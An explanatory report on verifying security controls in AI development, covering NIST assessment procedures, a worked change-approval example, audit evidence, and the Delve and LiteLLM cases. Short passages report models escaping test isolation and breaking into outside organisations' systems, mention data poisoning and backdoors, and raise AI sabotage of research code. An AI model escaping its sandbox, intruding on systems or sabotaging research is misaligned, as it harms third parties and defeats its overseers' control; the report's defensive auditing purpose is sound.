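# Verifying Security Controls in Machine Learning Development

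## Security controls in AI development and what it means to verify them

Organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) models use security controls to protect their training data, code, computing clusters and trained models from theft, tampering and misuse. A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a security failure, such as a login check or a rule that a second person must approve a change before it takes effect. Verification means finding out whether the controls do what their owners believe they do. Much of the method comes from auditing ordinary computer systems, and some of it works poorly for machine learning, where models learn their behaviour from data instead of following written rules.

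### From raw data to a released model

Data and code become a released model through a pipeline of data collection, preparation, training, evaluation, storage and release. Guides define the pipeline's scope differently. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the steps from sourcing data to integrating the model into other software. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), has nine stages and continues through the monitoring of models in use.

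Developers collect text, images and other records by scraping the web, buying data or taking it from their own products. Some datasets contain only links to the content. *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of LAION-400M, an image dataset made of links. The content behind a link can change after a reviewer approves it, so a training job may download different data. OWASP recommends keeping a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint computed from the content that changes if the content does.

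During preparation, engineers filter the records and convert them into a form that a model can learn from. In ordinary software companies, programmers usually work with made-up test data, and the sensitive records are kept in the live system. AI development tends to use the real data, as OWASP notes, because training needs it. A company that keeps its old security arrangements may therefore protect the live system but not the development environment, where engineers now handle sensitive records.

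Training uses data, code and a computing cluster to produce the weights, the numbers a model learns. Anyone with the weights file can run the model. Long training runs save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, so developers may have many files to guard before they have a product. Outside software libraries run in the same environment, where a malicious one could read or change the data. Many developers also use a reward model, a second model that scores the main model's answers to guide its training. Booth and colleagues recommend storing reward models apart from the main models and the data. They also recommend giving people only indirect access to weights, and ask developers to consider removing human access altogether.

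Evaluation depends on test questions that nobody has altered or leaked, and on a test environment, the closed set of machines where a developer finds out what its model can do. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), recommends checking the test data and model code for tampering during evaluation.

The developer stores and releases the model as a bundle that includes the weights, configuration files, the code that runs the model, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model processes. A change to any of these can alter what the model does, so a check that covers only the weights would miss changes to the other parts.

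### The main dangers

OpenSSF matched its nine stages against a list of ten machine-learning threats. Supply-chain attacks, which arrive through third-party libraries, datasets or models, appear at eight of the nine stages. Model theft appears only at planning, where OpenSSF lists every threat, and at serving, when users can already reach the model. That may suit a modest model behind a public interface, but a developer whose weights are worth stealing has to guard against theft from the first checkpoint onwards. Booth and colleagues list weight theft among the threats to development.

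RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls to protect model weights from organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 attack routes that the researchers rate as highly feasible, and a developer should be able to put them in place within six to twelve months. A separate RAND report identifies 44 attack routes to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. These insights are harder to protect than weights because they are not kept in one place.

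Insiders are hard to guard against because they already have permission. In January 2026 prosecutors in San Francisco won a conviction against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. BakerHostetler's *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026) reports evidence that more than 1,000 files on AI computing infrastructure left Google's systems. The activity involved routine credentials and approved tools, so a login check would not have stopped him. In October 2026 US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites people familiar with the company who said that anybody who could read OpenAI's code could also see technical details of many of its projects.

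Poisoning means planting records in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend, such as misbehaving when a particular phrase appears. Tampering has a similar effect but changes the code or the stored model. Both are harder to notice than theft because nothing is taken and the altered model may still pass its usual tests.

The newest danger on the list is a model that acts outside its test environment. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment and had then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own past tests, and what it found illustrates why controls need checking.

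### Building a control and showing that it works

After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three organisations. The models did not need an unknown flaw to get out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests, had left the machines online. Neither company knew this, and Anthropic had stated in its prompts that the models had no internet access. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic wrote that carefully validating every internet path before the tests began would have helped to find the problem sooner. It reported a fourth incident in a September follow-up and said it believed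 that none of the four would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

There was a requirement, people believed somebody had met it, and nobody complained for months, but none of this was evidence that they were right. Someone could have got evidence by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

To see how the vocabulary of verification fits together, take an invented developer, the example company, which trains language models and relies on five controls:

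- **Dataset approval:** a named reviewer checks the origin and content of each dataset before any training run uses it.
- **Change approval:** two people approve each change to training code before it takes effect.
- **Model signing:** the pipeline attaches a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, to each finished model, so that anyone who checks the signature can detect a later alteration.
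- **Weight access limits:** only listed people and services can read the files that hold weights.
- **Test-environment isolation:** the machines on which the company tests its models have no connection to the internet or to its other systems.

NIST defines controls as "the safeguards or countermeasures organizations implement to satisfy security requirements" (reproduced on the vendor page Truyo's *CA.L2-3.12.1*). When the example company's engineers install a signing tool, they have implemented a control, but they have not yet shown that the tool signs every model, that the key is safe, or that anyone rejects a model whose signature fails verification.

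NIST's glossary defines a *security control assessment* as testing or evaluating controls to determine how far they are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". To assess model signing, for example, an assessor might collect the models released in the past year, check their signatures, then alter a copy and see whether the release process rejects it. The definition doesn't require the assessor to be independent, so the engineer who installed the signing tool could do the assessment.

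An audit has stricter requirements than an assessment. The fullest definition in NIST's glossary entry for *audit* describes a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and evaluating it objectively against set criteria. Internal audits count, so the auditor can come from within the organization, but engineers cannot audit their own work. People often use "assessment" and "audit" interchangeably, which does little harm as long as someone asks who did the checking and what criteria they used.

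ISO's vocabulary *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies assessments by the interest of whoever performs them. A consultant whom the example company hires and directs does first-party work, even though she belongs to another firm. A customer who inspects the company before buying does second-party work, and ISO also counts regulators who protect consumers as second parties. Third-party work must be done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

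Certification belongs to this last group. Gaia-X's *Certification*, an entry in the glossary of a European data-infrastructure association, follows ISO in defining it as third-party attestation. Attestation means issuing a statement that someone has shown they meet specified requirements, and Gaia-X's *Attestation* repeats ISO's caution that such a statement is not by itself a legal guarantee. Much therefore depends on which requirements the certificate refers to. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) mentions a familiar example, ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. OWASP notes that this standard does not explicitly cover development environments. It calls for a company to list its assets and the threats to them, so the example company would have to add its training data and weights to that list itself.

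All this activity is meant to produce assurance, which current NIST publications define as grounds for justified confidence, supported by credible evidence, that a claim "has been or will be achieved". Assurance always applies to particular claims. Good evidence about the example company's model signing gives assurance that its files are the ones it signed, but no assurance about who has been reading the weights.

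### Why machine learning is harder to verify

A reviewer can learn what ordinary software will do by reading its code, but a machine learning model's behaviour also depends on its data. Booth and colleagues identify this blurring of code and data as a challenge specific to machine learning. At the example company, two careful people could approve every change to the training code while an attacker achieves the effect of a malicious code change through a dataset. Dataset approval therefore has to be as rigorous as change approval, even though no one can read all the data. A reviewer who checks a few hundred records out of many millions may well miss a handful of bad ones.

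Poisoning is hard to detect in finished weights because a person who opens the file sees only numbers. OpenSSF notes that security teams have to rely on indirect methods such as adversarial testing, and that current tools for explaining models have limited power to reveal a hidden backdoor. A valid signature does not show that a model is free of poisoning. As a partial solution, the same guide suggests running the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer, which then issues a tamper-proof statement linking the model, the test data and the score. This prevents anyone from misreporting the score, but it does not make the model easier to inspect.

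Repeating the work, another standard check, mostly fails in AI development. An outsider who doubts a software release can sometimes rebuild the program from the same source code and compare the two files bit for bit. Training rarely allows this because computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the outputs of models in use, identifies this as a major cause of results that do not reproduce. The order can change with the software version or the type of graphics processor (GPU), the chip on which most training runs. In training, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, the small discrepancies can accumulate until the final weights are different.

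*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce a published 150-million-parameter model. Two training runs used the same seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, and exactly the same starting weights and data order. The resulting models were still 1.12 apart on the paper's distance measure, compared with 1.41 for runs with different seeds, so sharing a seed reduced the distance by only about a fifth.

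There is some dispute about how fundamental the irreproducibility of machine learning is. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the US Software Engineering Institute, which regards irreproducibility as largely a myth that careful engineering can dispel. It also cites a team that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. It acknowledges, however, that exact results generally do not carry over between GPU types or training software versions, and that retraining a large language model costs too much for most people to try.

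*OPEN-1B* (2026) shows the careful engineering needed to make a training run replayable. Every operation has to give identical bits on any hardware, and a replay has to process the same pieces of text in the same order as the original cluster did. The project therefore defines its training data as one continuous stream, determined by the seed and the lists of source files, and saves a small record of the run's exact position in that stream. An auditor can then replay a single step on one consumer-grade device. A developer has to make these choices before training starts.

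*SciCheck* (2026) checks a few consecutive steps by repeating them from a recorded starting point and comparing the results, allowing for small arithmetic differences. It checks the run as a whole by judging whether it looks like a genuine run of the stated procedure. That judgement has two error rates, one for rejecting honest runs and one for accepting dishonest ones. The example company therefore cannot count on rerunning last spring's training to prove which data went in, and needs records made at the time.

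Those records go out of date quickly. Booth and colleagues describe building models as "still much more of an art than an exact science", and developers rework code and data over many rounds. Each retraining can change the model's behaviour, and OpenSSF observes that the pace leaves little time for manual security review. Automated scanners cover only part of what a manual review would, since they can flag a dangerous file permission but will not detect that an evaluation script tests too little. A change that makes an earlier test result untrue is usually called drift, and it is common in research pipelines.

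AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as programming on their own, now also write much of the code. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The article also raises the possibility that a capable model could subtly sabotage research code by fudging some numbers or steering researchers towards dead ends. Booth and colleagues make no distinction between human and AI-written code because they assume developers should check all of it before use. That approach works well enough for a vulnerability scan, but it helps less with a control such as the example company's change approval, which depends on how many people are involved. If an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, the company still has to decide whether she is a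 reviewer or the author.

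## Three claims to test: design, implementation and operation

When the example company states that two people approve every change to its training code, it makes three claims at once:

- Design: the control would meet its objective if it worked exactly as specified.
- Implementation: the control exists as specified.
- Operation: the control worked every time it should have, throughout a stated period.

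To test the design, an assessor checks whether the specification, which states who must do what, meets the objective. For change approval, the objective is that no single person can alter a training run. To test implementation, she compares the real system with the specification. To test operation, she needs a record of what happened over the whole period, perhaps six months. Auditors call this third test a test of operating effectiveness. A SOC 2 Type II report, a common kind of audit report on service companies, includes it, while a Type I report covers only a single date.

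Any of the claims can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the company's training system refuses datasets that the reviewer has not approved, and she checked all 40 datasets the company used last year. The implementation and operation claims both hold. But one dataset was a list of links, and after she approved it the owners of some linked pages replaced the content, so the training run downloaded text that nobody had checked. The fault is in the design, because the specification does not tie her approval to a hash of what she saw, and an assessor who only counted approvals would miss it.

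The limits on access to weights could be sound in design and implementation but still fail in operation. Only listed people and services could read the files when the company set up the limits in January and when an assessor looked in December. In May, though, an engineer moving the files to new storage opened the folder to all staff for nine days, which neither inspection could have revealed.

A failure of implementation alone is harder to picture, since a control that doesn't exist can hardly have worked. Suppose the specification for model signing requires the release system to reject any model whose signature fails verification, but nobody ever switched that check on. Instead, a release engineer verified each signature by hand, and all 14 models released during the year passed. The design is sound and no unverified model went out, but the mechanism is missing. A strict auditor would fairly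 object that the specified control never operated, and that the engineer's habit was a different control with the same result. Even so, a year of clean results gives little assurance that signatures will be checked when she is away.

More often, a failure of implementation causes the control to fail in operation too. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, the test machines were online from the start, so the isolation was never in place and could not work.

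The three parts of NIST's definition of an assessment differ slightly from design, implementation and operation. If a control is in place and operates as intended but does not produce the desired outcome, the design is probably at fault. One of NIST's configuration management controls, reproduced in *CM*, requires an organisation to recheck the affected controls after every system change, with a separate finding for each part of the definition. The definition does not set a period for testing operation, so the assessor has to choose one.

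### The NIST procedure step by step

The US government's general method for such tests is set out in *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2022), Special Publication 800-53A. It accompanies SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts the method for organisations outside the federal government that hold sensitive federal information. Any private company may use it voluntarily.

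An assessor starts by breaking the control into determination statements, each of which can be found true or false. Ross and Pillitteri list seven for control over system changes. The organisation has defined which types of change the control covers. It reviews proposed changes with explicit attention to security, and approves or rejects them on the same basis. It carries out the approved changes, documents them, monitors the activity around them and reviews that activity. Separate statements are useful because an organisation may do some of these things and neglect others. Restrictions on who can make changes have six statements, three for physical access and three for access through computer systems. In each case, the organisation has defined and documented the restrictions, approved them, and enforced them. A company that defined, documented and approved all its restrictions but enforced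 none would satisfy four of the six.

Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. For example, one requirement limits privileged accounts, those with special powers over a system, to people or roles the organisation chooses. The assessor first checks whether the organisation has made this choice. If it hasn't, she can record a failure before looking at any accounts.

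She then chooses what to look at. NIST lists four kinds of assessment object: specifications, mechanisms, activities and individuals. At the example company, these might be the change-approval policy, the server that holds the code, the weekly review of emergency changes, and the engineers who approve changes.

An assessor can examine an object by reading or inspecting it, interview people about it, or test it. A test exercises a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and compares the actual result with the expected one. Ross and Pillitteri suggest objects for each method but do not expect an assessor to use them all. According to the notes *800-53a*, which reproduce much of NIST's publication, this is because the quality of the results depends on how well the assessor can justify her choice of methods and objects.

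For each method she also sets the depth (how closely she looks) and the coverage (how much she looks at), each of which can be basic, focused or comprehensive. Reading only the approval policy gives less depth than reading the policy, the server's settings and the script that enforces them. Checking one code repository gives less coverage than checking all nine.

In testing, the depth value depends on how much the tester knows about the system's internals. NIST's glossary defines *focused testing* as testing that assumes some knowledge, also called grey-box testing. Comprehensive tests assume substantial knowledge, including design documents and source code. A comprehensive interview begins with broad questions and moves to probing ones where the answers call for them. Comprehensive coverage requires a "sufficiently large sample" of objects, plus any that the assessor considers particularly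 important, but no number is given for the sample size.

NIST associates comprehensive assessment with confidence that controls operate as intended "on an ongoing and consistent basis". A quick look at the documents and settings can support a claim that a control is implemented, but it provides very little evidence that the control worked as intended for six months.

The assessor gives each determination statement one of two findings. "Satisfied" means that the assessor has found the statement to be true. "Other than satisfied" covers everything else, and Ross and Pillitteri explain that this includes cases where the assessor could not get enough information to decide. An organisation that has lost its records therefore gets the same finding as one whose records show violations, so the assessor should write down the reason for the finding. If the organisation repairs something during the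 assessment, the assessor reassesses it before finishing the report.

In the foreword to the 2014 edition of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, NIST insisted that assessments are not about "checklists, simple pass-fail results, or generating paperwork". Although each finding has only two possible values, it applies to a single statement, and managers afterwards decide how much risk the failures create. One failed statement may matter little if another control covers the same danger.

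### Change approval as a worked example

Suppose the example company's policy reads: "Significant changes to training code must receive appropriate review before deployment, except in emergencies." An assessor cannot test this policy because she doesn't know which changes are significant, what review is appropriate, when a change counts as deployed, or who declares an emergency. The company has to settle these points, because if the assessor did so, she would be testing the company against her own rule.

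Published policies mix requirements that can be checked with wording that is open to interpretation. Tarleton State University's *CM-3*, a policy on changes to its information systems, requires a record of each controlled change that includes the approval decision, the date and the result. Anyone can check whether a record has those entries. Under the same policy, the change process should address the "identification and deployment for emergency changes", which leaves the system owners to decide what an emergency is.

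In an emergency, such as a security flaw in a running job, there may be no time to find a second reviewer. The example company therefore lets the engineer in charge of the shift admit a change with one approval, provided that another person reviews it within two working days.

Administrators are harder to deal with, because somebody must be able to repair the server that enforces the rule, and that person can usually switch the rule off. The company can keep the number of administrators small and record every suspension. One of NIST's controls in *CM* requires systems to generate records automatically when they enforce access restrictions, partly so that an organisation can act if it later discovers an unauthorised change. The company also needs to protect these records from the administrators, or someone who suspends the rule could delete the evidence.

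A rule about code can miss configuration changes. A training run takes its instructions from a program and from settings that name the data sources, the filtering thresholds and much else. An engineer can switch the run to a different dataset by changing one line in a settings file, without changing the code. NIST's change control covers configuration settings as well as software. The example company therefore applies the same rule to settings, including any that an engineer types in when launching a run.

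The vague sentence then becomes the six statements below. The assessor tests them for the period from 1 January to 30 June.

| Statement | Method | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps a list of every kind of file and setting that can alter a training run. | Examine the list; interview engineers about how they alter runs. | An engineer describes a route that is not on the list. |
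| The code server refuses a change to a listed file until two people other than the author have approved that exact version. | Test: submit one change with a single approval, and another that the author edits after the second approval. | The server accepts either change. |
| The cluster starts a run only if its code and settings match an approved version. | Test: launch a small run with one altered setting. | The run starts. |
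| Every change in the period had both approvals before any run used it, or went through the emergency route. | Examine the full change history against approvals and run logs. | One change did neither. |
| Every emergency change has a written reason, one prior approval and a second person's review within two working days. | Examine all emergency records; interview the people who approved them. | A record lacks any of these, or the review was late. |
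| Only three named administrators can suspend the rule, and the head of security reviews each suspension within a week. | Examine the permissions and the suspension log; test whether an administrator can edit the log. | A fourth account has the power, a review is missing, or the log accepts an edit. |

The list in the first row mostly concerns design, since an incomplete list would prevent the rule from meeting its objective even if everyone followed it. The tests of the server and the cluster concern implementation, and the history and the emergency records concern operation. In the row on administrators, the permissions concern implementation and the reviews concern operation. None of the statements rests on an interview alone, because an engineer's word that everybody follows the rule is weak evidence that they do. The phrase "other than the author" still leaves unclear who the author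 is when an AI agent wrote the change at an engineer's request.

Suppose the engineers know of no route that is missing from the list, and the server refuses both of the assessor's changes. She finds those two statements satisfied. But the cluster starts her run with the altered setting, because the launch program accepts options that override the approved file, so she finds the third statement other than satisfied.

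Of the 1,240 changes in the history, 1,214 have both approvals, 20 went through the emergency route, and an administrator entered the remaining six on a weekend in February without any approval. The statement covers every change, so the finding is other than satisfied, even though those six are less than half of one percent of the total. Two of the 20 emergency changes also fail, one because its review took 11 days and one because it was never reviewed.

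Three administrators can suspend the rule, as specified, and her attempt to edit the log fails. But the company deletes log entries after 90 days, so when she looks in mid-July the log reaches back only to mid-April. She cannot tell how often anybody suspended the rule before then, or whether the head of security reviewed it. The finding is again other than satisfied, this time for lack of information. NIST's change-control text leaves each organisation to set how long it keeps its records, and the company should have chosen a period longer than the one under assessment.

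SP 800-53A has no formula for combining six findings into one, and the company's managers would learn very little from a score of two out of six. A useful conclusion would be that the rule is sound and the code server enforces it, but that an engineer can alter a run at launch without approval and the company cannot show what its administrators did before mid-April.

Whether the launch problem is a failure of design or of implementation also depends on the wording of the rule. The old policy covered only training code, so the problem would have been a failure of design, and the remedy would have been to extend the rule. Under the new policy it is a failure of implementation, and somebody has to fix the launch program.

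### The AI Controls Matrix

NIST wrote its procedures for information systems in general. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a catalogue specifically for AI, the AI Controls Matrix, which has 18 domains. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), released in June, is for assessors of companies that develop and train models. Each entry has a short control specification followed by numbered steps for the assessor.

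The closest match to change approval is the control on source code management, AIS-12. The assessor verifies that version control covers the model code, preprocessing scripts, training pipelines and evaluation logic, and that peer review is mandatory for training, preprocessing and evaluation scripts. She also looks for completed reviews and traceable approvals in the records. Most of these checks can give a clear answer. But the control does not specify how many reviewers a change needs or what happens to an approval if the author edits the change afterwards. It also omits training settings, which appear under the control on baselines, CCC-06. There, the assessor traces a sample of changes from the approval record to the linked versions of code, data, configuration and model files.

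CCC-04, the control on unauthorised changes, covers more of the training process. The assessor obtains a complete inventory of models, including those still in development, and checks it against model registries, dataset access logs and training pipelines. For a sample of models, she collects a list of all the people and automated systems, such as the training pipeline, that can modify them.

She then checks that the list is complete. The Cloud Security Alliance tells her to read the logic of the script that produced it and compare the result with identity systems and login records. This is sensible because a script that omits automated accounts will leave the most powerful accounts off a list that looks complete. Next, she examines who can start training runs, read datasets, and handle weights and checkpoints. She also tests that unauthorised staff cannot start retraining or alter parameters,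 which gives a clear result because each attempt either succeeds or fails.

The control for isolation is AIS-13, which covers sandboxing, or running software in a closed environment. The assessor reviews how the company isolates training data, separates different customers' fine-tuning jobs, protects weights, and keeps pre-training apart from fine-tuning. Her inventory must include training infrastructure and evaluation environments. She examines the configuration of a sample of components and reviews evidence of others' tests, but no step has her try to reach an outside address from inside the environment. That test would have exposed the open connections in Anthropic's incidents.

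Much of the wording is too loose for a clear pass or fail. Under CCC-04, the assessor confirms that access is "properly restricted", that the check covered a "balanced sample" of models, and that "appropriate changes" had safety evaluations. Under AIS-13, she judges whether isolation is "proportionate" to a model's capabilities and whether the organisation shows "a commitment to continuously enhancing" its sandboxes. It is hard to imagine a result that would fail that last test. None of the three controls has a threshold, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same company.

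There is a case for the loose wording, because a matrix for model providers has to fit both a ten-person firm that fine-tunes other people's models and a developer whose weights are worth stealing. The Cloud Security Alliance also tells auditors to use professional judgement because the technology changes quickly. NIST leaves plenty to the organisation too, but it marks many of the open points as blanks and has the assessor check that they have been filled in. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines leave points open by using ordinary adjectives, so an assessor can miss that a decision is needed.

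The method used for the change-approval policy also works for the claim "Access to modify the model is properly restricted." For the example company, this claim could become three statements: the head of research has approved a dated list of people and services that may alter weights; every account with that permission is on the list; and the storage system blocks attempts by accounts that are not on it.

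Some phrases can't be tested until the company supplies a number. CCC-07 covers detecting departures from a baseline. The assessor introduces artificial faults and checks that alerts arrive "within expected timeframes", so the company must already have written down how many minutes it expects. The same control covers monitoring for "training reproducibility deviations". Two training runs with the same seed can end with different weights for harmless reasons, so the company has to decide how large a difference should raise an alert.

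## What counts as audit evidence

The assessor's findings about the example company can be no better than the evidence behind them, which consists of permission lists, approval histories, log entries and the results of her own attempts to break the rules. Auditors judge evidence by its quantity and quality. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the standards for auditors of US listed companies, calls these sufficiency and appropriateness in AS 1105, its standard on audit evidence. Evidence is appropriate if it is relevant, meaning it bears on the claim under test, and reliable, meaning the assessor has good reason to believe it. The International Standards on Auditing use the same terms, as do the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), under which accountants write SOC 2 reports.

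An assessor might be checking the claim that only listed people and services could read the example company's weights in May. An accurate printout of December's permissions is reliable but irrelevant, because someone could have changed them between the two months. A spreadsheet where the storage manager typed the names of everyone who opened the files in May is relevant, but the assessor has only the manager's word that it is accurate.

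The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on the risk and on the quality of each item. The PCAOB warns that an auditor cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. Fifty screenshots of the same settings page, for example, are hardly better than one. The number of items to check from a long history is calculated separately, using sampling methods.

### Where the evidence comes from

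Evidence that the assessor gathers herself is usually the most reliable. If she tries to copy a weights file using an account that isn't on the access list, she sees for herself whether the attempt is blocked. But she sees only what happens at that moment, and staff who know she is watching may follow a rule that they ignore on other days.

Logs record activity on days when the auditor was not present. The storage system automatically adds an entry each time an account reads a weights file. But people decide what the system records, how long it keeps the entries and who may delete them, so under AS 1105 the reliability of a company's internal information depends partly on the company's controls over that information. Records held by an outside firm, such as a cloud provider's bills for computing time, are stronger evidence because the company's staff cannot rewrite them.

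Policies, minutes, spreadsheets and screenshots are weaker again, because staff prepare them, sometimes in order to pass the audit. Whoever takes a screenshot chooses when to take it and can change the setting back a minute later. It is better for the assessor to export the settings herself, or at least to watch an administrator do it.

Oral statements rank last as audit evidence. Under AS 1105, an auditor cannot base a conclusion about a control's effectiveness on staff's answers alone. Staff are still worth questioning, partly because people sometimes disclose things against their own interest. For example, an engineer might mention that the team bypassed the approval rule one weekend in February. He gains nothing by saying so, and the assessor now knows which dates to check.

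This ranking is a starting point, and agreement between sources can mislead. A written policy, a staff training slide and a manager's answer may match because the manager and the slide's author both read the policy. In that case, the three together are one piece of evidence about the policy, not about what anybody did.

### What to ask of a log

Suppose the example company gives the assessor its log of reads of the weights files from 1 January to 30 June.

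The auditor first checks whether the log is complete. If the storage system numbers its entries from 1 to 3,900 and she counts 3,861, then 39 are missing. Numbering cannot reveal events that the system never recorded, so she also compares the log with a separate source. The cluster's job history might list 212 jobs that loaded a checkpoint, each of which should have left an entry. If nine have none, there is a way to read the weights that the log does not cover. Similarly, the approval system lists only the changes that went through it, so she has to get her complete list of changes from the code history and the record of training runs.

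The assessor then finds out who could have altered the log. Some systems make alterations detectable by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. If somebody edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. But an administrator who can rewrite the whole file can edit an entry and recompute every later hash, or delete the last entries, without breaking the chain. The company therefore has to send the latest hash, perhaps every hour, to a place the administrator cannot reach. The assessor recomputes the chain and compares it with the hashes stored there.

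A log that starts and ends on the right dates may still have gaps. Four days without entries in April could mean that nobody opened the files or that the logging had failed. A harmless test read every hour would distinguish the two, because a missing test entry would show a failure. The log also has to include changes to permissions. Otherwise it would not show that the folder was open to all staff for nine days in May, unless somebody outside the list opened a file.

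Finally, she asks whether the log shows that the control acted or only that it existed. An entry recording that the storage system refused a read by an unlisted account on 14 March shows that the access rule acted, while an entry recording that the rule was on does not. If there are no refusals in six months, either no unlisted account tried to read the data or the rule blocks nothing, and she has to attempt such a read herself to find out which. Similarly, two approvals within four seconds of the arrival of a 2,000-line change show that the approval system ran, but are hardly evidence that anyone reviewed the change.

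### Weak and strong evidence for the five controls

| Control | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset approval | A spreadsheet with "approved" typed beside each dataset | For every training run, the hash that the loading program computed from the data, matched to the hash in the reviewer's dated approval |
| Change approval | A screenshot of the setting that requires two approvals | The full code history, which the assessor exports herself, with both approvals for each exact version and the log of runs that used it |
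| Model signing | The signing policy and a record of the tool's installation | Signatures that the assessor checks on the files customers download, and the release system's refusal of a copy that she has altered |
| Weight access limits | The storage manager's current list of permitted people | A log of every read and every permission change in the period, kept where storage administrators cannot edit it |
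| Test-environment isolation | A network diagram, or a supplier's word that the machines are offline | Failed attempts to reach outside addresses from inside the environment, and traffic records for every day of testing |

Nearly everything in the middle column would look the same if the control had failed. The signing policy would have the same wording in a year when nobody signed anything, and Anthropic was just as sure that its test machines were offline when they were in fact online. Before accepting an item, an assessor can ask whether it would have looked different if the control had failed.

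Strong evidence has limits too. Matching hashes show that the company trained on the data the reviewer approved, but not that the reviewer read it carefully.

### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 a dispute over fabricated evidence reached the AI industry. Delve, a US startup founded in 2023, sells software that prepares companies for security audits, mainly for SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In late December 2025 several hundred of its clients received an email saying that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to their confidential audit reports, and that Delve had written those reports itself. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that the claims were false but acknowledged that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports.

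In March, an anonymous client of Delve published a long investigation with users at other client companies. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the software offered clients ready-made evidence to accept with a click, including minutes of board meetings that never took place and a risk assessment that listed the same ten risks for every client. When the client's company forgot to enrol some existing employees before the audit period began, Delve allegedly marked their training, background checks and laptop security as complete. The company's public security page reportedly listed impressive measures before anyone had done any work.

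The leaked files were stronger evidence than one client's recollections. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them and found the same sentence about endpoint security in 493. The 259 Type II reports, which cover a whole period, all contained the same tests and results. Some drafts included the auditor's verdict before the client had supplied a signature or a description of its systems.

Some of the shared results are also very unlikely. An auditor may properly write that she could not test a control because nothing happened to trigger it. According to DeepDelver, every Type II report had this result for the same four controls, including the deletion of a customer's data when the customer leaves. If each company independently had a 95% chance of losing no customers during its audit period, which is generous, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 590,000.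 For another control, cyber insurance, the result concerned security incidents and did not mention insurance. An auditor who had tested that control would have asked to see the insurance policy.

DeepDelver is an anonymous, dissatisfied customer who says their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, which is a reason for caution about what they report hearing on sales calls. The comparison of the reports depends less on DeepDelver's credibility, because anyone with the files can repeat the search, and Kaushik's email had acknowledged that the links led to draft reports. The drafts cannot show what the audit firms did before signing, so the allegation that auditors approved the reports without real checks is harder to establish than the allegation that the drafts came from a template.

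Delve's defence addressed that weaker point. On 20 March, according to TechInformed, the company said that it does not conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue final reports and opinions, and that customers may bring their own auditor. It also described the supposed pre-filled evidence as standard templates, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Templates can explain identical lists of controls, and perhaps identical test procedures, but not test results that somebody wrote before the tests. On 24 March Delve offered its customers free re-audits and independent penetration tests.

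### The malware in LiteLLM

On the same day, an attacker published two malicious versions (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) of LiteLLM, a software library that lets developers call more than 100 AI models through one interface. PyPI, the public index of Python software, counted about 3.5 million LiteLLM downloads a day at the end of the month. The malicious versions collected passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials from the computers that installed them and sent them to a domain outside LiteLLM's control. PyPI quarantined the versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). A researcher at the firm FutureSearch told TechInformed that a bug in the malware caused a crash that exposed it.

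LiteLLM advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 certification. In *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*, Apostol names Delve as the company responsible for both, and TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the earlier certification work. On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it would seek both again with another compliance company, Vanta, and was looking for independent auditors.

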